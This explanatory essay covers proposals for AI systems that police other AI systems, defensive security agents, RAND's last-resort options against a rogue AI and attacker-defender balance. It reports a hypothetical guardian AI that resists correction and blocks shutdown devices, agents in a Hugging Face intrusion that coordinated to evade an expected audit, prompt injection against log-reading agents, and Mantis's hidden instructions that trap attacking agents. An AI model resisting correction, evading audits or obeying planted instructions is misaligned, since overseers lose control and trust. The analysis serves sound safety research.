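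Nielsen, who asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", is somewhat encouraged that most existing systems are badly designed. They usually have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, so there are obvious improvements still to try. He also thinks surveillance tends towards monopoly more than computing does, which would make it easier to control than the spread of dangerous AI. But a monopoly also makes surveillance dangerous in the wrong hands, and it fits poorly with his wish for competition among the watchers.

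His example of a system that puts its users first is the messaging service Signal. When a US grand jury demanded data on two phone numbers in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates when one account was created and last connected, because it had kept nothing else. A service that keeps so little data protects its users very well against a government that changes the rules, but it also can't detect a plot among them.

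## Proposals for AI systems that police other AI systems

In most monitoring, software flags suspicious activity and people decide how to respond. People may be too slow when the activity comes from an AI agent. Hugging Face, for example, needed its own AI agents to read the log of the intrusion. Several writers would go further and have AI systems watch, and sometimes stop, other AI systems.

The AI researcher Goertzel suggested a single guardian, the *AI Nanny*, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would keep dangerous technology under control while humanity decided what kind of future it wanted. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a network of many AI systems that would act together as *AI police* against any system trying to grow without limit. In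 WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), David Brin proposed a looser network of *rival AIs* that would compete for rewards by exposing one another's misconduct.

Critch and Krueger (2020) are more cautious in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They use the term *existential safety system* for a partly autonomous organisation of people, software or both that exists mainly to protect the public from threats to human survival. Most of their examples only warn human authorities.

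| Design | What it watches | What it may do | Who commands it | How it would come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Everything that worldwide surveillance can reach, online and in the physical world | Block dangerous technologies, acting through robots, factories, vehicles and buildings | Nobody from day to day; it follows preset goals for up to 200 years | One party installs it without asking, or the most powerful governments cooperate |
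| AI police | Other AI systems, especially any that improve themselves without limit | Stop or contain them | The members jointly, by negotiation | Many AI projects share their results and reach similar abilities at about the same time |
| Rival AIs | One another | Denounce misconduct and refuse to deal with unidentified systems | No central authority; Brin declines to design the courts | People and companies reward whistle-blowing and insist on verified identities |
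| Existential safety systems | Factories, new technologies, and conflicts between states, companies or AI systems | Warn people; in one example, help to issue shutdown commands | Human authorities, probably from rival countries | Governments build them or adapt existing agencies |

### A single guardian

Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it while human officials become less and less able to keep watch. He doesn't want a permanent ban on new technology. He thinks a temporary AI guardian would give people more time, and would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that they could trust with the future.

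Its preset goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its work, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. It would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also strongly resist changing these goals.

Some of these rules could work against the people they are meant to protect. A device for switching off the guardian would threaten its work, so the guardian might try to stop anyone from building one. If the designers had made a mistake in its goals, it would resist correction. Goertzel proposes adding a goal of staying open-minded about whether it has misunderstood its other goals, but he admits that it could misunderstand this goal too.

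Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection in 2012. As Turchin and colleagues summarise it, making the guardian safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Anyone who could build a safe guardian would then be close to building the safe superintelligence that the guardian was meant to give them time to develop.

Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and that a guardian which doesn't redesign itself avoids this. That probably does make the task easier, but the designers would still have to specify the goals correctly and check that the guardian had them. Goertzel calls the guardian "mildly superhuman" but also suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, and people would find it very hard to check the reasoning of such a system.

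*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal to check a highly capable AI system through a chain of less capable ones. People would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would check a slightly more capable one, and so on. If a chain had ten checks, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

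Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a weaker guardian, whose power comes from large amounts of data rather than general intelligence. People could control it more easily, but a more capable rogue AI could also outwit it more easily. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection therefore applies most strongly to the guardians most able to police other AI systems.

### Four premises of the network design

In a network, no single member has to be perfect, because the others can restrain one that goes wrong. Goertzel himself co-wrote a proposal of this kind with Joel Pitt in 2012. Turchin and colleagues think AI police could grow out of ordinary commercial products, such as safety software that companies sell like antivirus programs. They also mention the specialised AI services that Eric Drexler described in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. The case for a network depends on four premises:

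1. The members together are stronger than any one rogue.
2. They notice the rogue in time.
3. They stay willing to act against it.
4. Defence is not much harder than attack.

**Strength.** If AI projects share their research, an outsider who cannot use all of it will tend to fall behind. Turchin and colleagues expect that if a member breaks away to improve itself, the rest will stay ahead of it "for some time", probably long enough to stop it. How long they stay ahead depends mainly on how fast the rogue improves. If the network starts with 100 times the rogue's ability and does not improve, a rogue that doubles its ability every month catches up in 6.6 months. Making the network ten times stronger delays this by only another 3.3 months. If the rogue doubles its ability every day, it catches up with the original network in less than a week.

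The abilities of a group's members also don't simply add up. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. But unlike the chess team, AI police could deny a rogue AI the computers and money it needs.

A larger network also contains more AI systems that could go rogue. If each AI project has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a rogue system, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent with ten projects and 63 per cent with 100. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom and others which found that the risk is lower when fewer teams compete.

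A company that runs a platform for AI agents can monitor how they interact on it. On the open internet, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, no platform mediates their interactions, so by default nobody is responsible for monitoring them or can see enough to do so. Organisations could voluntarily pool their observations, but methods for doing this are at an early stage.

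*Norms at a Price* (2026) adds that agents can observe a smaller share of one another's interactions as their population grows. If each agent can follow ten conversations between other agents, a population of 1,000 can cover 2 per cent of its 499,500 possible pairs, while a population of a million can cover only 0.002 per cent. But if each agent deals with just 100 others, coverage stays at 20 per cent however large the population. Limiting the number of partners an agent may have would therefore keep coverage from falling, but it would also make agents less useful.

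According to *Norms at a Price*, training by reward can at best produce agents that follow rules when they expect someone to catch them. An AI police officer with this flaw might neglect its duty whenever nobody was checking. The paper cites an independent investigation of the Hugging Face case, which found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through their improvised message board, partly to evade the scoring system they expected to audit them. Some put their own tasks at risk to help the group. These agents were working for one company, so they weren't rivals in Brin's sense, but the case is still a reason to doubt that agents will police others of their own kind.

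Brin proposes rewarding whistle-blowers with memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Such rewards could also encourage false accusations. Suppose an accuser gains *R* if the accusation proves right and loses *C* if it proves wrong. It can expect to gain from accusing whenever the chance of being right is greater than *C* ÷ (*R* + *C*). With no penalty, it has reason to report any suspicion, however weak. A penalty nine times the reward would deter it from reporting any suspicion less than 90 per cent likely to be right, including some that are probably right.

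Rivals may also find it more profitable to cooperate against everyone else. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition "really the only method that ever tamed human predators", and gives lawyers, businesses and scientists as examples. But lawyers and businesses compete under laws that a state enforces, and his design leaves open how rules would be enforced.

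Goertzel's defence of a single guardian, the AI Nanny, is also an argument against Brin's proposal for rival AIs. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to systems competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the AI Nanny would have no equals. Brin wants his AI systems to be roughly equal and to compete, so by Goertzel's reasoning they would tend to seek resources and power.

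Turchin and colleagues accept that a dangerous AI might act locally and kill everybody quickly, for example with a very large cobalt bomb or an engineered virus, but they reply that many AI systems would probably have enough control over one another to prevent this or contain the results. That helps only if the network detects the preparations. Defenders can often restore damaged computer systems from backups, but deaths from a disease are irreversible. The network design is therefore much more convincing against a rogue AI that grows slowly and stays inside computers than against one that can start a pandemic.

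### The immune system comparison

Turchin and colleagues compare AI police to the immune system, which can stop a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. The comparison makes it easier to believe that many limited defenders without a central commander can protect something much larger. But cancer still kills nearly 10 million people a year, often after tumour cells have evolved ways to hide from immune cells or switch them off. In autoimmune diseases, the immune system attacks healthy tissue, and AI police could similarly attack harmless software or people.

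A species can survive such failures because it has many members, and evolution has tested immune systems on countless animals. Humanity has only one civilisation to test a network on. The cells of a body also share nearly all their genes, so they have a common interest in its survival. Turchin and colleagues want the network's members to have different goals, so that a mistake in one goal cannot determine everything the network does. This is sensible, but it gives the members less reason to defend the network as a whole.

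*Norms at a Price* draws on the biologist Michael Levin's account of cancer, in which a cancer cell is no more selfish than other cells but has lost contact with the body and pursues narrower goals. The agents in the Hugging Face case, by contrast, took risks for the group, as healthy cells do for the body, but the group's aims conflicted with those of its operators. A defence that looks only for members working against the group would have missed them.

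### Rules for large populations of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a detailed plan for overseeing many agents at once. They think human-level general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might find company filings for a financial report, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth coordinate the work. Testing each agent separately would not show what the group can do.

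One proposal would put AI agents in a controlled market with monitored gates to the outside world. Each agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a legally responsible owner, and would register a role that determines which tools and data it can use. The agent would deposit a bond before taking on a high-risk task, and an AI judge would check the result before the agent received payment. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

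Automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop the market if, for example, agents suddenly began to trade much faster. Software would also map which agents deal with one another and look for stable groups with heavy traffic, because these groups might be turning into what Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". Trained human overseers could intervene.

This plan supplies many of the rules and penalties that Brin leaves out, but the bond has limits. If an agent keeps whatever it gains and the market catches one offence in five, the bond must exceed five times the gain to deter the agent. No realistic bond could cover the damage from a pandemic. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they acknowledge that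 risks are hard to estimate in advance.

The plan's largest gap is that a rogue agent could stay outside the market, or enter it under somebody else's identity, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that nobody has deployed at scale the institutions proposed for open environments. For now, the plan is much better suited to a company that controls which agents it admits than to the whole internet.

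### Guardians with the same flaws

A network of AI systems that police each other helps if one member goes wrong, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it does not help if most members have the same flaw. Those members might even unite against people instead of against a rogue system. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly argues that a language model supervising agents built like itself can share their biases, and that several such supervisors may all fail together.

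If five guardians each miss 10 per cent of rogues and their misses are independent, only one rogue in 100,000 gets past all five. But if half of each guardian's misses come from a flaw that all five share, about 5 per cent of rogues get past them all. Adding another hundred guardians with the same flaw would not lower that figure.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* recommends using different kinds of evidence and separating the supervisors' powers. Buying guardians from several companies would help less than it seems, because many models are trained on much the same text by similar methods. A limit on payments or a human auditor is more likely than another language model to catch what the first one misses. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say their layers of defence would be robust only if they mostly fail for different reasons. They don't measure whether they do, and this would be one of the most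 useful things to test before relying on such a system.

### Systems that only warn

Critch and Krueger give four examples of existential safety systems. Three would only warn people. The first would watch for a group or region that was becoming able to build a destructive technology easily, the second would forecast dangerous inventions, and the third would predict catastrophic conflicts. The fourth would also take part in enforcement, by helping to issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems.

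A system that only warns is much easier to make safe than one with an army of robots, because people have a chance to notice its mistakes before anyone acts. But they may also fail to act on a correct warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

People may also stop questioning the system. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a worry that as the medical profession comes to trust APACHE, a program that advises doctors, doctors may follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. Officials with a few minutes to respond to a warning would be under even more pressure to do what the software recommended. If they did, the system would be making the decisions, although formally it only gave advice.

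### Who commands the guardians

A government that controls a worldwide guardian could use it against rivals and critics as well as dangerous AI. Turchin thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, is most likely to build a narrow version. The service would use AI to gain a decisive advantage, take over the world and then set up AI police. He says this plan is "not what we recommend" and warns that it could lead to a world war or a corrupt global dictatorship. He also worries that nobody would watch the people in charge of the system.

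Goertzel replies to the fear of tyranny by saying that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, which an AI need not share. Even if he is right about the AI, this does not protect against the people who choose its goals.

A network's clearest advantage over a single guardian is that it spreads power more widely, but somebody may still control a part that every member needs. In the WIRED article, Brin wants each advanced AI to keep a "soul kernel" in a specific piece of hardware, so that others can verify its identity. The hardware's owner could disown the AI, which would then have to find another trusted host. If a few cloud companies hosted most of the kernels, those companies, or the governments with power over them, could decide which guardians kept operating. The central directory of identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose has a similar weakness.

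Critch and Krueger suggest that each member of a diverse committee could have the power to start shutting down an AI system. This would make it harder for one country to turn a guardian against the others, but it would also let any country that disliked being watched switch the guardian off. The committee would need to discuss a shutdown without the system finding out, which would be very difficult if the system were connected to worldwide surveillance, as the AI Nanny would be. Critch and Krueger expect strong pressure to give rival countries a share in running any existential safety system, and warn that if the countries cannot agree, nobody may ever build one.

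## What defensive AI agents can do now

Many companies already use *defensive agents*, which find, block or repair damage from hostile people or AI systems, but nobody has built one that protects the whole world. These agents fix software flaws before attackers can use them, spot intruders, and work out what the intruders did. Defenders rarely use them to disable hostile agents on other people's computers.

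### Finding and repairing software flaws

The best controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted 70 known flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. Elsewhere DARPA gives the shares as 86 and 68 per cent, which would fit the same counts out of 63 flaws. It gives 37 and 25 per cent for the semifinal a year earlier.

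DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, counting each team's successes separately and including tasks that only proved a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 different flaws, which is about $8,300 per patched flaw.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, CyberScoop reports. This was a serious gap because most operating systems and many industrial devices run on code written in C.

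AI companies have since used their models on real software at a much larger scale. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 human-reviewed security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The same month, OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that found 92 per cent of the known and planted flaws in its test collection.

The largest programme with published figures is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an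 older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities by the end of July.

Most of the flaws are probably real. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 1,587 (91 per cent) as genuine but only 1,094 (62 per cent) as serious.

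Repairing software flaws has been much slower than finding them. By 22 May, open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Each patch took two weeks on average. Volunteers run many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write patches. Companies repaired their own code faster. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

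VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows a widening gap between findings and fixes in open-source software. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's public record gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, bringing the totals to 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells security data and is openly scornful of the project. The number of fixes is also probably too low, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but even several times as many fixes would not close the gap.

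People also have to check the findings. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by October, when it began to offer projects unreviewed reports, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 unreviewed reports and accepted six as flaws, all of low severity. Curl may be an unusually hard case because security researchers have examined it for years. Still, the 24 per cent acceptance rate is far below the 94 per cent that Anthropic claims for its reviewed findings, and each wrong report takes up a volunteer's time.

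Having AI also write the patches would speed up repairs, but The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites tests by two security companies in which AI-written patches introduced new weaknesses. A bad patch in a popular program can break thousands of systems at once, so someone still has to test the patches AI writes.

### Spotting and investigating intrusions

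The public evidence on intrusions consists mostly of individual cases, which give no error rates, such as the share of intrusions that AI systems miss. Hugging Face's language model helped reveal the July break-in. At one of the Glasswing banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for dangerous people. Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them. The 1,000 false alarms would be too many for a small security team to check. If an AI agent investigated each one and correctly dismissed 98 per cent, people would have only 20 left to check. Investigating alarms is probably the most useful thing AI does for detection at present, though the agent may also dismiss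 a real attack.

Investigating a past intrusion is easier for agents, because the records stay the same and a person can check the conclusions. Hugging Face used AI agents for this, and Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the 2025 espionage campaign. However, an intruder can write text into the records, including instructions meant for any AI system that reads them. Investigators can limit this danger by giving the agent a copy of the records and no permission to change anything else.

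Companies have adopted all these uses quickly because the agent works on systems whose owners have agreed to it. If the agent makes a mistake, the owner can usually undo the change or restart the machine.

### Why defenders rarely disable hostile agents

A company is free to stop an agent on its own machines by blocking an address, canceling an access key or shutting down a server. The operator of a rogue agent can also switch it off. To disable an agent that runs elsewhere, the company would have to enter someone else's computer.

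That computer may well belong to another victim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from a machine that an innocent customer was renting. If Hugging Face had sent a program to wipe that machine, the program would have destroyed the customer's work and perhaps the evidence, and the agents would have carried on from elsewhere. A hijacked hospital server may also be running equipment that patients need.

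It would usually be a crime as well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act forbid entering other people's computers without permission, and neither makes an exception for self-defence. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither bill passed.

Police can sometimes get a court's permission to delete malicious software from other people's computers. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese hackers, from about 4,258 American computers. French investigators had gained control of the server that sent PlugX its orders, and the program already contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not harm anything else, then obtained warrants. An AI agent may have no command to delete itself, and it could react to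 an attempt to remove it.

In 2024, researchers at George Mason University built Mantis, a system that avoids some of these problems. It uses hidden instructions, like those in Palisade Research's decoy server, to trap an attacking agent in pointless work or make it open its own machine to the defender. In their tests, Mantis succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Wasting the agent's time harms no bystander and doesn't require entering another computer, so defenders could do it lawfully in most places. But like Palisade's decoy, Mantis works only on agents that obey such instructions.

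### The worm that removed another worm

In August 2003 Blaster, a *worm* (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week after it appeared, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to download Microsoft's patch to close the flaw. Its author programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004 or after 120 days.

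Welchia deleted Blaster, but Microsoft said the worm did not always install the patch. Each copy also looked for new targets by sending a stream of short messages to see which addresses answered. If an office had 1,000 infected machines and each sent 100 messages of 92 bytes a second, together they would use about 74 megabits a second, or three-quarters of the capacity of a typical office network at the time. This traffic flooded some networks. In September the US State Department found Welchia on its network and shut the network down for nine hours to remove it.

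Welchia's author seems to have meant well and chose the right target. The worm did harm because it acted on a huge number of machines without information about what else they were doing, and because its author had no way to recall it. Its expiry date didn't help the State Department because that date was still months away. A modern AI agent could treat each machine more carefully, but its behavior would be harder to predict, and its owner might find it just as hard to recall.

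### Three last resorts

A government might accept a great deal of damage to stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US think tank RAND, examines three options that the United States could in principle carry out quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

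| Option | What it would do | Main cost | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI | Compete with the rogue for computers, or hunt it down and delete it | People might lose control of the new AI too | The rogue may be more capable |
| Internet shutdown | Stop the rogue from spreading and its copies from coordinating | Disrupts banks, hospitals, utilities and the armed forces | Too many alternative routes; copies keep running |
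| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage the electronics and power supply that the rogue needs | Wrecks power grids and risks nuclear war | Buildings shield computers; the effect is unpredictable |

**Specialised AI** could be built to fight a rogue AI in two ways. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread much as Welchia did, copying itself onto as many computers as possible, and use up their processing power so that the rogue could not. Its makers could include an off switch, but the rogue might find and use it. The other version, a "hunter/killer" AI, would remove the rogue from each machine. To win, it might need as much independence as the rogue has, and people might then be unable to control it. Its biggest advantage would be computing power, since governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have only the machines it could break into. Vermeer thinks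 specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built such a system for this purpose.

The simplest target for an internet shutdown is DNS, the internet's directory of names. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A rogue AI could also avoid DNS by storing the numerical addresses it needs.

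A government could instead try to make the largest carriers stop telling other networks which addresses they can reach. That would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those carriers are outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, because networks connect through more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, satellites, and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic but not stop it all. Any shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without using the internet to coordinate.

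A nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy a small device. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded too.

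Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, and all of it about 1,500. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer lists four conditions for success: the pulse must do enough damage, there must be enough suitable weapons, the attack must harm the rogue AI more than humanity, and other countries must not retaliate. If each condition independently had a 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6 per cent.

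Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, and anything that requires long negotiation. He thinks these might work better if governments planned them together in advance. That is a good reason to prepare now, because most of the local measures would also help in a smaller incident and none requires a nuclear weapon.

### How officials responded in RAND's exercises

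Vermeer also helped run four exercises that tested how the US government might decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario. Players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

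The players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise, for example to stop China from moving on Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The government could not do both. Fear of further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive action, so uncertainty about who was responsible could push a real government towards war with a country that had not attacked it.

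The players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might control, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. But they concluded that the government's ability to switch off specific systems, rather than everything, was poor. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, including foreign ones, and had no plan for getting it.

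These exercises show how people reason about such a crisis, but they don't measure how often people would get it right. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Each session lasted two hours. The scenario supplied the correct attribution after a week, whereas a real government might wait longer or get a wrong answer. But the conflict between the responses doesn't depend on who took part, and it makes fast attribution valuable even to a government that cannot stop the agents.

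### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

An attacker and a defender can use the same model to find the same flaw. The attacker then has to write one working attack, while the defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine that runs the program. AI has made finding flaws much faster for both, but it has done far less to speed up installing patches.

Suppose 10,000 machines need a patch, and each day 5 per cent of those still without it install it. The table shows how many are unprotected when an attack is ready, and what happens if owners install patches twice as fast:

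| Attack ready after | Unprotected at 5 per cent a day | Unprotected at 10 per cent a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 2,100 | about 400 |
| 5 days | about 7,700 | about 5,900 |
| 1 day | 9,500 | 9,000 |

Installing patches twice as fast protects four-fifths of the machines that would otherwise be exposed to a slow attacker, but about one in twenty of those exposed to an attacker who needs just a day. Attackers were speeding up even before AI agents could help them much. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. A system like exploit_agent, which works out attacks from patches, could shorten this time further, because each new patch would immediately help attackers target owners who have not installed it.

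So far, the flaws that Anthropic has found have led to few attacks. Of the 442 flaws, VulnCheck knows of only two that criminals have used, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Defenders may also have acted before attackers could, since the catalogue mostly covers flaws already known to the software's developers. Many attackers don't need a new flaw when they can use a stolen password, which no patch will stop. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected, though he thinks AI will change some of the reasons for this.

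Access to the strongest models matters too. Safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most security work, but *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scheme under which vetted professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. The Hacker News reports that in one test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user, 46 for someone with basic defensive access, and none for someone approved to carry out test attacks.

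This gives approved defenders a lead over criminals who follow the normal route to a model. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains one program may lack the time or staff to apply, or to deal with hundreds of findings if accepted. Criminals can use stolen accounts or downloaded models, and a state can build its own model. Anthropic expected in May that many other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, so the lead may last only months.

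For now, AI probably favours defenders who control their own code, have access to a strong model and can update their users automatically, as Mozilla does with Firefox. It probably favours attackers against everyone who depends on old equipment, slow suppliers or unpaid volunteers. A rogue agent looking for computers to run on would have no reason to attack Firefox when it could attack millions of machines that nobody has updated. The owners of those machines would gain more from automatic updates and a second login check than from another list of software flaws.
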